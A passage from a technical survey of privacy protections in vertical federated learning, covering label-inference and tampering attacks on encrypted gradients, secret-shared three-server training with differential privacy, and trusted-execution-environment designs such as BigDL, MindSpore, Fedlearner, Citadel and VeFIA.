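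These results apply to models that add up the parties' outputs and apply a fixed function, as in the loan example. A trainable top model would make the errors harder to interpret. The attack also became more accurate as the number of classes rose, up to a point, so a yes/no label may be harder to recover than the table suggests. Separately, Hu and Song (2022) studied a class of open-source logistic regression systems in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* They found that one party could recover the other's labels, or a single column, if the batch size met certain conditions, regardless of the encryption used. They propose differential privacy as a remedy.

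Liu, Zou and colleagues instead have the label party train on disguised labels that only it can convert back to the real ones. This blocked their attack and reduced accuracy less than adding noise did, but they warn that it doesn't work against an attacker who has labelled examples.

Encryption also does not prevent tampering. Since anyone can do arithmetic on homomorphically encrypted numbers, a feature party can alter the encrypted gradients without reading them. In some tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of the records that carried a hidden marker, while staying accurate on the rest. The attacker needed to know as few as one record with that label.

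More recent work strengthens the case against relying on encrypted messages. Jiang and colleagues list nine label attacks, including their own LEA, and six of them still work when the protocol protects the messages about individual records. LEA needs only the attacker's own gradient from the first round, though if the top model is trainable, its starting weights must also be positive. On the breast cancer records, a feature party with 28 of the 30 columns could correctly sort 93% of patients into two groups before training began. It used the gradient only to tell which group was which, and a party that knew most tumours in the data were benign could tell them apart without the gradient.

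The sceptical findings of Liu, Xu and colleagues don't change this, since they concern attacks on embeddings and not on gradients.

### Splitting the weights between two parties

In SFedV, a feature party never learns its weights, so it cannot see its gradient. *BLINDFL* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2022) achieves the same with two parties and no outside authority by splitting every weight into two pieces. If the insurer's weight is 0.5, the insurer might hold 0.9 and the bank −0.4. The bank's weights are split the same way, so neither party knows its complete weights or could run its local model alone.

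To calculate its contribution, the insurer multiplies the diagnosis by its own piece of the weight and by an encrypted copy of the bank's piece. The bank does the same with its columns. They exchange the encrypted results with random numbers mixed in, much as in secure forward aggregation, and the bank gets the total, 0.7. It then sends the insurer the encrypted errors. The insurer calculates its encrypted gradient, subtracts a random number and sends the result to the bank to decrypt. The insurer uses the random number to update its piece of the weight, and the bank uses the decrypted result to update the other piece, so neither sees the gradient.

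Fu and colleagues restrict what the feature party may learn, down to the signs of its weights, because its contributions alone can reveal the labels. This restriction also blocks attacks that infer labels from the feature party's own embeddings, which encrypting messages can't do.

The insurer's column has weaker protection. Fu and colleagues prove that infinitely many versions of it fit what the bank sees, but the proof lets the column contain any numbers, not just zeros and ones. The bank can also calculate the gradient for its own weights from its columns and the errors, so it knows how much its contribution changed between two rounds. Subtracting this from the change in the total gives the change in the insurer's contribution, which is 0 for customers without the diagnosis and some other number for those with it, as in secure forward aggregation.

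Both designs hide the insurer's contribution at the start of training, but the bank can follow how it changes afterwards because it sees every customer's total. Fu and colleagues also describe a version in which the two parties run the top model jointly, so the bank doesn't see the totals. They note that a top model run by one party is more common in practice because it is more efficient.

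## Dividing the server's work among several operators and adding noise

In most of the designs described so far, some party sees a value for each customer, such as the total, the error or the label. Several organisations can avoid this by sharing the server's work through secure multiparty computation. Each organisation's machine holds random-looking pieces of every number, and the machines calculate on the pieces without putting them together.

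Jin and colleagues at Visa Research use it to train a top model on three servers. They also add noise to the gradients to limit what the finished model reveals about any one person.

### Splitting a number among three servers

Suppose the insurer wants to share its contribution of 0.5, which becomes 5 after scaling by 10. Numbers again wrap around at 100. The insurer picks two random numbers, 61 and 82, and calculates the third piece, 62, so that the three add up to 205, which wraps to 5. It then sends each server two of the three pieces.

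| Server | Pieces it holds | Piece it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 and 62 | 61 |
| B | 62 and 61 | 82 |
| C | 61 and 82 | 62 |

Server A can add its two pieces to get 44, but the missing piece could be anything from 0 to 99, so every contribution remains equally possible. Any two servers together hold all three pieces and could recover the number.

The servers can add shared numbers without communicating. Each server adds the pieces it holds of the bank's, the insurer's and the retailer's contributions, and the result is its piece of the total.

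Multiplying takes more work, and it is the reason each server holds two pieces. If the top model has a trainable weight for the insurer's embedding, the gradient for that weight is the customer's error times the embedding. Call the error $e$ and the embedding $h$:

$$e\,h=(e_1+e_2+e_3)(h_1+h_2+h_3)$$

Multiplying this out gives nine products. Each server has the pieces for four of them, and the servers divide the work so that each calculates three. For example, an error of −0.3 scales to −3, wraps to 97, and is split into the pieces 40, 25 and 32. Server A calculates 25 × 82 + 25 × 62 + 32 × 82 = 6,224, which wraps to 24. Server B gets 16 and server C gets 45. These add up to 85, which stands for −15. Both factors were scaled by 10, so dividing by 100 gives −0.15, which equals −0.3 × 0.5.

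Each server then adds a fresh random number to its result and sends a copy of the sum to its neighbour. The three random numbers cancel out when added together. Every server then holds two pieces of the answer again and can continue. Comparisons and exponentials need more complex protocols, some of which work on the individual bits of a number.

### Training on the pieces

In Jin and colleagues' basic design, each party starts with a local model that it has already trained on other data, and it doesn't change that model during joint training. One pass over the data then goes as follows:

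1. Each party runs its local model on all its records and sends the embeddings to the servers in pieces. The label party does the same with the labels.
2. The servers place the parties' embeddings side by side, run the top model and calculate a separate gradient for each record.
3. They shrink any gradient that is too large, which is known as clipping.
4. They add up the gradients in a batch, add random noise and update the top model. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next batch.

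The top model's weights stay in pieces too. The servers put together only the finished model.

Clipping limits how much one record can influence an update. If $g_j$ is the gradient for record $j$ and $\gamma$ is the limit, the servers use

$$\bar g_j=\frac{g_j}{\max(1,\;\lVert g_j\rVert/\gamma)}$$

where $\lVert g_j\rVert$ is the gradient's length. The limit in the tests was 1.2, so a gradient of length 3 shrinks to 1.2 and one of length 0.8 stays as it is. The noise comes from a bell curve whose width is the same limit times a noise multiplier, $\sigma$. The servers generate it jointly before training, in pieces, so no server knows the noise and none can subtract it.

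Because the local models don't change, the parties send their embeddings once and get nothing back during training. A feature party therefore receives no errors whose signs reveal labels, and no server receives summed gradients like those CAFE exploited. The parties can also run large local networks as ordinary software, since only the top model needs the slow joint calculation.

This protection covers only training. Scoring a customer with the finished model also requires combining that customer's embeddings. If the bank did this with readable embeddings, it would see, for existing customers, the same numbers that the servers had kept in pieces during training. To prevent this, the servers would have to do the scoring on pieces as well.

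### What ε promises

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training, one with a person's record and one without it. Training $A$ satisfies it if, for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two datasets. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell from the result which dataset produced it. The second number, δ, allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and Jin and colleagues set it to 0.00001.

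Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a customer's record was in the data can become at most 73% sure after seeing the result if ε is 1, and at most 99.97% sure if ε is 8. These are worst cases, and known attacks usually fall far short of them. But a system that reports ε = 8 has a weak formal guarantee, so the case for its privacy rests mainly on how real attacks perform.

The guarantee also holds no matter how anyone later analyses the finished model or what other data they combine it with.

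In vertical training, the parties already know who is in the data because they matched their records, so the insurer's secret is the diagnosis. Jin and colleagues' proof assumes that one record can change a sum by at most the clipping limit, which is right if the record is removed. But changing the diagnosis from 0 to 1 could in principle reverse the direction of the record's gradient, which would change the sum by up to twice the limit. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) note in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* that a guarantee for replacing a record needs roughly twice as much noise as one for removing it. The ε that protects the diagnosis may therefore be as much as twice the stated one.

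### Keeping batches secret

Random batches normally allow a system to add less noise, because an observer who doesn't know which batch contains a training example can't tell which noisy update to examine. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training photographs, so with batches of 128, each photograph is in one of about 390 batches per pass.

The parties in vertical training can't keep the order of their rows secret from each other, because they have to send matching rows. This is true whether the servers or the parties choose the order, because the parties have to know it to follow it.

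Jin and colleagues' first remedy is for the servers to shuffle the records after receiving them. The servers can do this without the parties because they already hold every embedding and label in pieces. Two servers rearrange the rows in a random order that the third doesn't know, then split the numbers into fresh pieces for all three. Each pair takes a turn, so each server doesn't know one of the three rearrangements, and none knows the final order. The servers shuffle again before each pass.

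The ε reported for this version is probably too low because the calculation treats every batch as a fresh random sample, whereas shuffling puts each record in exactly one batch per pass. Annamalai and colleagues measured the difference by simulating attacks on the noise settings of published models that used this shortcut.

| Published setting | Batches per pass | Stated ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
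| CIFAR-10 photographs | 11 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 photographs | 440 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 781 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

With 390 batches per pass, the Visa tests look more like the second row than the first, although the gap also depends on the amount of noise. The simulated attacker was very strong, however, because it chose the gradients of all the records and saw every noisy update. An attacker against the shuffling version sees only the finished top model, so the extra leakage in practice is likely to be much smaller.

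There is also a floor on the noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that for one shuffled pass with $M$ batches, the noise multiplier must be at least

$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}$$

or else the strongest possible attacker gains a large advantage. For 390 batches the threshold is about 0.29. With less noise than that, this attacker could tell the two datasets apart while making each kind of mistake at most about 28% of the time. The attacker again sees every update.

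Another way to close the gap is to assign each record to a random batch independently of the others. The batches then vary in size, but the privacy is easier to calculate. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) treats this as a workable substitute for shuffling. According to *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026), it also gives more accurate models for the same privacy than sampling each batch independently.

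### Noise that partly cancels

The second remedy leaves the batches known to everyone and makes better use of the noise. It avoids shuffling, which takes time on a large dataset.

With ordinary noise, each step adds a new random error to the model's weights, and the errors build up. Jin and colleagues instead subtract part of the earlier noise at each step. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are independent random numbers, one of their two settings adds

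$$z_1,\qquad z_2-\tfrac12 z_1,\qquad z_3-\tfrac12 z_2-\tfrac18 z_1$$

in the first three steps. The weights depend on the sum of all the updates, and the noise in that sum is now $z_3+\tfrac12 z_2+\tfrac38 z_1$. Its variance is 1.39 times that of a single random number, compared with 3 times for independent noise.

The pattern is public, so an observer can reverse the cancellation, and the random numbers must therefore be larger, about 1.7 times as large for the 390 steps of one pass. Even so, the noise in the weights after one pass is only about 15% of what independent noise would leave at the same ε, if the batches aren't secret in either case.

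This version needs each record to reappear at a fixed interval, which already happens in vertical training because the order never changes. Its ε doesn't depend on keeping the batches secret, so the problem with shuffling doesn't affect it. Jin and colleagues treat the two remedies as alternatives, but *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) calculates the privacy guarantee when correlated noise and random batches are used together.

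### Updating the local models too

A party may start without a good local model. To improve it during joint training, the party needs the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding of each record. Adding enough noise to protect all these gradients would leave them too noisy to train on. Running the local models on the servers would also protect the gradients, but the servers' work would grow with the size of the models.

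Jin and colleagues avoid this problem. Each party chooses one layer of its local model, calculates how each embedding would change with that layer's weights, and sends the results to the servers in pieces. The servers use them to calculate the layer's gradient for each record, which they clip together with the top model's gradient. They then sum the clipped gradients over the batch, add noise and return the noisy sum to the party.

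The party now has one equation for each weight in the layer. It knows its own figures but not the gradients for the individual embeddings. It estimates these gradients with ridge regression, a standard method for solving noisy equations, and uses the estimates to update its local model. A stable solution needs at least as many weights as unknowns. With batches of 128 and 1,000 numbers per embedding, there are 128,000 unknowns.

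The calculation closely resembles the attack in which Liu, Zou and colleagues recovered labels from a feature party's own gradients. Here the protocol has the party do this calculation, and only the noise limits what it learns about the labels. Jin and colleagues argue that differential privacy prevents label recovery, but they didn't run a label attack. Their claim is too strong at ε = 8, where the formal limit allows near certainty about one person's label. The parties also have to know which records each gradient refers to, so this version can't use secret shuffling and relies on the correlated noise.

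### Accuracy on divided images

The tests used CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters in 26 classes. Two parties each held part of every image and ran a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. The top model was a single layer. The parties had trained their local models on public data, either ImageNet, a large set of photographs, or CIFAR-100, which is closer in style to CIFAR-10. Each accuracy is the average of four runs.

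The table shows accuracy after 20 passes through the data, with ε = 8 for the protected versions. For correlated noise, it shows accuracy for the better of the two settings the researchers tried.

| Private data | Earlier training | No protection | Secret shuffle | Correlated noise | Correlated noise, local models updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 90.0% | 73.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
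| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.4% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| EMNIST | ImageNet | 94.1% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.2% |

Protection lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points, but noise may not be the main reason. With CIFAR-100 as the pretraining data, the shuffling version reached 81.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 81.7% at ε = 10. If noise were the main cause, raising ε that much should have improved accuracy more. Much of the gap probably comes from the local models, which the unprotected runs updated and the shuffling version kept fixed. A run with fixed local models and no noise would settle the question, but the published results don't include one.

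Updating the local models with noisy estimates recovered little of the loss. At ε = 8, it added 0.1 to 0.7 points but greatly increased computing time and traffic.

Training for longer helped some versions and hurt others. After 100 passes on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pretraining, the unprotected model improved to 93.5% and the version with correlated noise to 74.3%, while the shuffling version fell to 72.9%. With CIFAR-100 pretraining, the shuffling version improved to 83.0%. Every pass uses the private data again, so keeping ε at 8 requires more noise in each step, which can cancel the benefit of the extra training. At ε = 1, the shuffling version with ImageNet pretraining had a larger drop, from 69.4% to 63.7%.

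The correlated noise needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet training and ε = 1, one setting reached 69.3% accuracy and the other 51.7%. Choosing the better setting based on these results also uses private data, and the stated ε doesn't cover that use.

Results depend heavily on the earlier training data. Changing it from ImageNet to CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 points, closing about half of the gap to the unprotected model. A bank and an insurer would have trouble finding a public dataset that resembles their customer records as closely as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10. Small top models on raw columns might avoid the problem, but the tests cover only images.

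### Why the servers should add the noise

A party that trusts no server can add noise to its own embeddings before sending them. Jin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, again with ImageNet training and 100 passes. At ε = 8 the model was 24.0% accurate, compared with 72.9% for the shuffling version. At ε = 1 its accuracy was 10.3%, about the same as guessing. Each party must add enough noise to every embedding to hide a whole record, whereas servers add noise once, to the sum of 128 clipped gradients.

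An earlier attempt at local noise reported better results, but they aren't directly comparable because its privacy guarantee was weaker. In *Flexible Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning with Adaptive Feature Embeddings*, Mi, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached 48.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 55.1% when they stretched the embeddings to fill the allowed range and pushed those of different classes apart before adding the noise. They set δ to 0.01, a thousand times looser than in the Visa tests, and chose large values of ε.

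Comparisons at the same ε can be misleading too. Jin and colleagues tried a version in which the servers announce a random batch to the parties at each step, but ε is calculated as though the batch were secret. At ε = 4 it reached 84.5% after 100 passes, compared with 71.8% for the best older method in that test. Jin and colleagues don't recommend this version, because the parties know who is in each batch and the stated ε doesn't hold against them.

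With accurate privacy accounting, the advantage over older methods is modest. After 20 passes at ε = 8, the version that updates local models reached 73.6%, compared with 71.7% for FedBCD, in which parties make several local updates between exchanges. At ε = 1, the two were nearly level, at 68.5% and 68.2%.

### The membership test

Jin and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell if an image had been in the training data. The attacker could only query the finished model, and used images from outside the training set to estimate what a typical response looked like. Half of the test images were from the training data, and guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. After 100 training passes over CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC was 0.68 against the unprotected model and at most 0.52 against the protected models at ε = 8.

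This is good evidence that the attack fails, but some of the improvement may not come from the noise. The unprotected runs trained whole ResNet-18 networks on the private images, and these have far more capacity to memorise individual examples than a single top layer.

Mi and colleagues' results suggest that the test may also be uninformative for customer tables. Their membership attack on CIFAR-10 was 65.8% accurate without protection and 52% to 55% accurate with it. On census records with a yes/no income label, it was only 51.5% accurate even without protection, so the noise had almost nothing to prevent. A bank and an insurer that have matched their customers also already know whose records are in the training data. A test of whether the bank could infer a diagnosis would be more useful, but neither team ran one.

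### Servers that collude or cheat

The three-server design tolerates one curious server, which learns nothing from its own pieces. If two servers pool their pieces, they can read every embedding and every label. The noise doesn't prevent this, because it protects only what the servers release. Privacy therefore depends as much on who runs the servers as on the cryptography. If the bank, the insurer and the retailer ran one server each, any two of them could together read the third's embeddings.

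The design also assumes that the servers follow the protocol. Jin and colleagues' argument that cheating would harm the operators too much holds only if someone would notice the cheating. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues (2025) studied joint training under the same assumption and found that a cheating server could corrupt the model or expose training data with almost no risk of detection. Jin and colleagues cite this paper in support of their assumption, and Rahul Rachuri of Visa Research co-wrote both papers.

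The Visa design could use existing protocols that detect cheating, because its protocols for operations such as multiplication and comparison can be swapped for others. The published tests all use protocols that assume honest behaviour.

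## Running the server's work inside a trusted execution environment

In the three-server design, any two operators can combine their pieces and read everything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) needs only one machine and one operator. The server's program works on readable numbers, but the processor stops the machine's owner from reading them. The bank, the insurer and the retailer then depend less on the company that runs the server and more on the processor's manufacturer.

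### What the hardware does

Companies often run their servers on virtual machines rented from a cloud provider. The hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one computer, can normally read and change all their memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, note that cloud companies limit this power with background checks and access audits, which are promises about staff behaviour. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to limit it, through isolation, memory encryption, remote attestation and sealed storage.

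Isolation controls which software can access which memory. In Intel SGX, a program sets aside a protected region of memory called an enclave, and only code inside the enclave can use the data there. Other software, including the operating system, can call the enclave only at entry points fixed in advance.

Main memory sits on separate chips, so the processor encrypts protected data before writing them to memory and decrypts them when it reads them back. In AMD's design, SEV-SNP, a small security processor creates a separate key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides where each block of data sits, so it could try to put back an old block that is correctly encrypted. SEV-SNP therefore checks memory accesses against a table of which machine owns each block, and the virtual machine can detect a swap.

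Remote attestation lets a remote party check what code is running in the trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the code loaded at the start and signs a report containing this hash, called the measurement. The signing key traces back to values set in the chip during manufacturing. The remote party verifies the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one. The two will differ if even one line of the program has been changed.

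The enclave may need to save its state so that training can resume after a restart, but anything it saves ends up on the operator's disk. With sealed storage, the program encrypts these files with a key that the processor derives from its own secret and the program's identity, so other programs and other machines can't derive it. The operator can't read a sealed file but can give the enclave an older copy. If the program adds differential privacy noise, the operator could rerun the same step many times from the same file, collect many noisy versions of one gradient, and average the noise away. The program needs a separate safeguard against this, such as a counter that only goes up.

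The operator can also switch the machine off at any time, which stops the training but reveals nothing.

### From the insurer's 0.5 to its gradient

Suppose a cloud company runs the coordinating server for the loan model. The bank, the insurer and the retailer have all read the server's program and computed its measurement. The insurer's contribution of 0.5 then takes the following path:

1. The cloud company starts the enclave. The program creates a key pair inside it, and the private key never leaves.
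2. The hardware signs a report containing the program's measurement and a fingerprint of the new public key.
3. The insurer checks the signature, the measurement and the fingerprint. It then agrees on a session key with the enclave, using the same kind of key agreement that produces masks in secure aggregation.
4. The insurer encrypts 0.5 with the session key. The cloud company's network carries the encrypted message to the enclave.
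5. The program decrypts 0.5, adds the bank's 0.2 and the retailer's 0.1, and gets 0.8. With the bank's label, which arrived over its own encrypted connection, it calculates the error, −0.31.
6. The program encrypts −0.31 for the insurer, which decrypts it and raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.531.

Without the fingerprint in the second step, the cloud company could forward a genuine enclave report, substitute its own public key for the enclave's, and read everything the insurer sent.

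The cloud company cannot read any of the values that an unprotected server would expose to it. It can still see who connects, when, and how large the messages are, which is usually enough to work out the batch size. It may also learn something from how the program uses the processor and memory, a weakness that attackers have exploited in practice.

Unlike masking, this arrangement doesn't restrict the server to sums. The program can concatenate embeddings, run any top model and skip a party that drops out without repairing any masks. But the insurer still receives −0.31, whose sign reveals the bank's label. The finished model also carries information about the people in the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point about confidential training in general. A TEE provides input privacy, but output privacy requires another measure, such as having the program add noise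 before it releases anything.

BigDL's *Trusted FL (Federated Learning)* documents an open-source toolkit that follows this pattern. The whole coordinating server runs in SGX, and the parties can check it by remote attestation before they train. The toolkit includes a demonstration with two parties that hold different columns, but it skips matching their records, so a real deployment would have to add that step and decide who learns which records match.

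### Enclaves, protected virtual machines and GPUs

SGX isolates a single program, so the parties have less code to trust. But most software relies on operating system functions that an enclave lacks, so developers add a compatibility layer such as Gramine to supply them. Early SGX also offered little memory. *A TEE-Based Federated Privacy Protection Method* (2024) gives the limit as 256 megabytes for the first version and up to a terabyte for the second.

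AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, identifies a main advantage of this approach: existing programs take less effort to move. The drawback is that the entire operating system must also be trusted, because a flaw anywhere in it can expose the data.

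Attestation also covers less of a protected virtual machine than its users may assume. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard report mainly covers the memory contents at start-up and can miss the operating system's kernel and main file system. Whoever controls the virtual machine can also change it after the report. An insurer could therefore receive a valid report and still send its embeddings to a modified program. The paper closes this gap with extra checks on the machine image and the software packages that run in it.

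Neural networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which had no comparable protection in 2021. NVIDIA's H100 now extends the protected area across the CPU and the GPU and encrypts traffic between them. *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's federated learning framework FLARE, describes a server that combines the parties' updates inside a TEE, with support for H100 and the newer Blackwell GPUs. The parties then have to verify both the CPU and the GPU. FLARE's *Confidential Computing* page lists separate attestation components for AMD CPUs, Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs.

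Older GPUs can still do part of the work. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the TEE holds the model and generates the noise for differential privacy, while an unprotected GPU calculates the gradients. The TEE recalculates a random sample of the results to catch cheating. This gives an auditor evidence that the training added the right noise. This design wouldn't hide the insurer's embeddings from the GPU's operator, because the GPU has to read the data it computes on.

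### Where published designs draw the boundary

The five designs below protect different parts of the calculation. BigDL protects the coordinating server. *Vertical Federated*, from the documentation of Huawei's machine learning framework MindSpore, describes a design that protects one layer of the network. A guide in Intel's Confidential Computing Zoo, a collection of worked examples, shows how to protect the training programs in Fedlearner, ByteDance's federated learning framework. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) spreads the training over many enclaves to hide both the data and the model. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents VeFIA, a system that uses a TEE to check a feature party's work when the finished model makes predictions.

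| Design | Inside the TEE | Who runs the machine | What that operator can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigDL | the coordinating server | a third party | message sizes and timing |
| MindSpore | the layer that joins the embeddings | the label party | the labels, the top model, the joining layer's output and that output's gradient |
| Fedlearner | each party's training program | each party runs its own | its own columns, message sizes and timing |
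| Citadel | gradient calculation and aggregation | a cloud company | message sizes and timing |
| VeFIA | the first layers of the feature party's local model | the feature party | its own columns and local model |

### MindSpore's single protected layer

In MindSpore's design, the feature party encrypts its embedding and sends it to the label party, which can't read it and passes it to an SGX enclave on its own machine. The enclave decrypts the embedding, combines it with the label party's embedding in a joining layer and returns the result unencrypted. The label party then runs the top model, compares the prediction with the label and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the joining layer's output. The enclave uses that gradient to update the layer's weights and calculate the feature party's gradient, which it encrypts and sends to the feature party.

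The label party therefore never receives the other party's embedding, but for every customer it receives a combination of the two embeddings, one of which it knows. If the bank is the label party and holds identical data about two customers, different outputs from the joining layer for them in the same batch mean that the insurer's embeddings must differ. When the insurer has only the diagnosis column, the outputs for customers with identical bank data take just two values, which separate those customers by diagnosis as completely as the unprotected contributions did.

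Recovering the exact embedding is harder because the joining layer's weights stay in the enclave. In the published example, the feature party supplies two numbers per customer and the layer returns two. If the weights leaked, the label party would have two equations in two unknowns, which it could often solve. Moving the top model and the loss into the enclave too would remove this exposure. The label party would then have to send its labels into the enclave, but during training it would get back only its own gradient for each customer.

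The example code is a local demonstration and doesn't provide even the protection described. The label party's program receives the feature party's embedding unencrypted and only then encrypts it. The walkthrough also has no attestation step, so an insurer can't distinguish a genuine enclave from an ordinary program that the bank wrote to decrypt the embeddings. MindSpore marks the feature as experimental, which seems right.

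### Fedlearner with a training program in SGX at each party

In Intel's guide, a media platform shows advertisements for an online shop, and the two companies train a joint model to predict which viewers will click and buy. Each company runs its own workers, which calculate gradients, and its own parameter servers, which store and update the weights. The workers and parameter servers all run in SGX through Gramine.

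The workers check each other when they connect. Each one puts its signed report in the certificate it presents during the usual encryption handshake. The other worker verifies the report with Intel's software and compares four values with its settings: the program's measurement, the identity of the program's signer, a product number and a security version. The connection opens only if all four match.

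In the 2024 paper on this design, by researchers at Everbright Bank's credit card centre and Peking University, the enclaves create their connection keys internally, so neither company can decrypt the traffic on its own machine. In the loan example, the bank would see neither the insurer's 0.5 nor the total of 0.8. The insurer wouldn't see the error of −0.31, which would go straight to the enclave that updates its local model. This prevents the leak through the sign of the error, which still occurs when only the coordinating server runs in a TEE.

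The protection then depends on who can decrypt the saved files. Fedlearner encrypts the models it writes to disk. If the insurer could decrypt a copy of its local model after every batch, it could subtract one set of weights from the next and recover its gradient. Liu, Zou and colleagues inferred labels from a feature party's own gradients alone. The companies would do better to release only the final weights.

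The paper claims its system protects against malicious participants, but one adjustment weakens that claim. Gramine checks the hashes of files on a "trusted" list but not those on an "allowed" list. To shorten start-up, the researchers moved some basic Python libraries to the allowed list, which cut the number of checked files from 110,000 to 8,000. A dishonest bank could then replace one of these libraries on its own machine. The measurement would still match, and the altered library would run inside the enclave, where the insurer's embeddings are readable.

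The paper also reports that hashing the training data stops poisoning, in which a party trains on false data. But a hash can only detect changes made after it is computed, not records that were already false. The researchers concede that in such a case it only helps to trace who supplied them. Their security tests covered attempts to penetrate the hardware, captured network traffic and encrypted files, and all gave the expected results. None measured what a company could infer from its own finished model or from the predictions it receives.

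In Intel's guide, both companies copy the expected measurement from the label party's build log. This lets the feature party confirm only that its partner is running the program that the label party built. To check the program itself, the feature party has to build the same source code and compare the two measurements.

### Citadel and the code that nobody wants to show

Attestation is useful only to someone who knows what the measured program does. This is a problem when a company treats its model's training methods as a trade secret, but the hospitals or banks supplying the data want to read any code that touches it. Citadel splits the program in two. Each data owner has a training enclave that runs open code to calculate gradients from its data, and the model owner has one aggregator enclave that runs private code to update the model.

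PALÆMON, a service that itself runs in an enclave, handles attestation for everyone. The owners attest it once, give it their encryption keys and specify which program may receive which key. It then attests the other enclaves and releases the keys to them. The training enclaves fetch the encrypted data and model from ordinary cloud storage and decrypt them inside.

The data owners can't inspect the aggregator's private code, so Citadel hides their separate gradients from it with masks. Because everyone can attest a shared administrative enclave, the masks need no key agreement between pairs of parties. For $N$ data owners, the administrative enclave draws $N-1$ random masks and sets the last one so that they cancel:

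$$m_N=-(m_1+m_2+\dots+m_{N-1})$$

Instead of using masks, Citadel can also have the training enclaves add up their gradients among themselves and send only the final total to the aggregator.

The cloud company sees only encrypted data, but the model owner gets the summed gradients and the finished model. Zhang and colleagues don't protect against membership inference or data extraction by the model owner, and they leave out side channels and attacks that restore old files. They argue that a model owner and some data owners can't collude against another, because the theft would need extra code in an enclave and the honest owner would notice it on review. But the colluders could do the calculation outside the enclave. The model owner has the weights and the sums, so if the colluding data owners share their records and know which ones each batch used, the group can recompute those owners' gradients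 and subtract them from the sums.

Citadel's tests split the data by rows. With columns split between companies, the aggregator would need a total for each customer, and the model owner could study those totals just as an ordinary server could. But hiding the model from a bank would stop it from subtracting its own contribution from the total without the model owner's help, because the bank wouldn't know its own weights.

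Its successor, Citadel++, by Chen, Dethise and colleagues, protects better against collusion. The system masks and clips the parties' gradients and adds noise to them before they reach the code that updates the model, so the differential privacy guarantee holds even if companies collude. Reviewers also don't need to read the model owner's code, because it runs in a sandbox without network access, inside protected virtual machines, and all its output must pass through the noise mechanism. They need to read only the open code of the sandbox and the noise mechanism. If someone alters that code, its measurement changes and the key service withholds the data keys.

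### VeFIA and checking a partner's predictions

The designs above mostly protect a feature party from whoever runs the server, but VeFIA protects the label party from a dishonest feature party. For example, a bank that pays a payment company for each customer the company helps to score cannot tell whether the company used the agreed data and model. Huang and colleagues found that a dishonest feature party could lower the accuracy of joint predictions by 34% on average. Existing detectors, which look for unusual embeddings, caught only 29% of the altered predictions.

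In VeFIA, the feature party computes every requested prediction on its ordinary hardware, and a TEE on its premises recalculates a secret random sample of them. The TEE first checks that the hashes of the data and model match those of the stored data and the tested model. If the TEE's result differs from the feature party's, the requesting party knows that the feature party altered the prediction. In the tests, these comparisons found every altered prediction in the sample and raised no false alarms.

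The bank can therefore detect cheating without rechecking everything. If the company alters a share $K$ of its answers, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss it is

$$(1-K)^n$$

Huang and colleagues report a 99.99% chance of detection once more than 5.4% of predictions are false. With $K=0.054$, the formula gives 166 checks. A company that altered only 1% of its answers would pass all 166 checks about 19% of the time, and the bank would need around 920 checks for a 99.99% chance of detection.

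The recalculation reduces the feature party's privacy. A TEE is slow for large networks, so it runs only the first layers and sends the intermediate results to the coordinator, which runs the rest. Those results can reveal the input. VeFIA therefore trains the network to keep less information about the private columns at that point, and reports that this cut the risk of leakage by 72.9% on average, with a 0.51% loss in accuracy. The remaining risk is new, because without VeFIA the coordinator wouldn't receive these results. The coordinator also passes both parties' embeddings to the label party, so VeFIA doesn't protect against the attacks on embeddings.

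A matching hash means only that the data haven't changed since the company registered them. An insurer that registered false diagnoses at the start would pass every check.

### Moving the columns into the enclave

Companies that trust a TEE with their embeddings could also trust it with their columns. SecretFlow's *TEE示例*, a Chinese-language tutorial, merges several parties' data inside a TEE to train boosted trees. In *TeeApps*, from SecretFlow's sister project TrustFlow, each party encrypts its dataset and registers the key with Capsule Manager, which stores the keys and attests the training program. *TeeApps* supports second-generation SGX, Intel TDX and a Chinese equivalent from Hygon.

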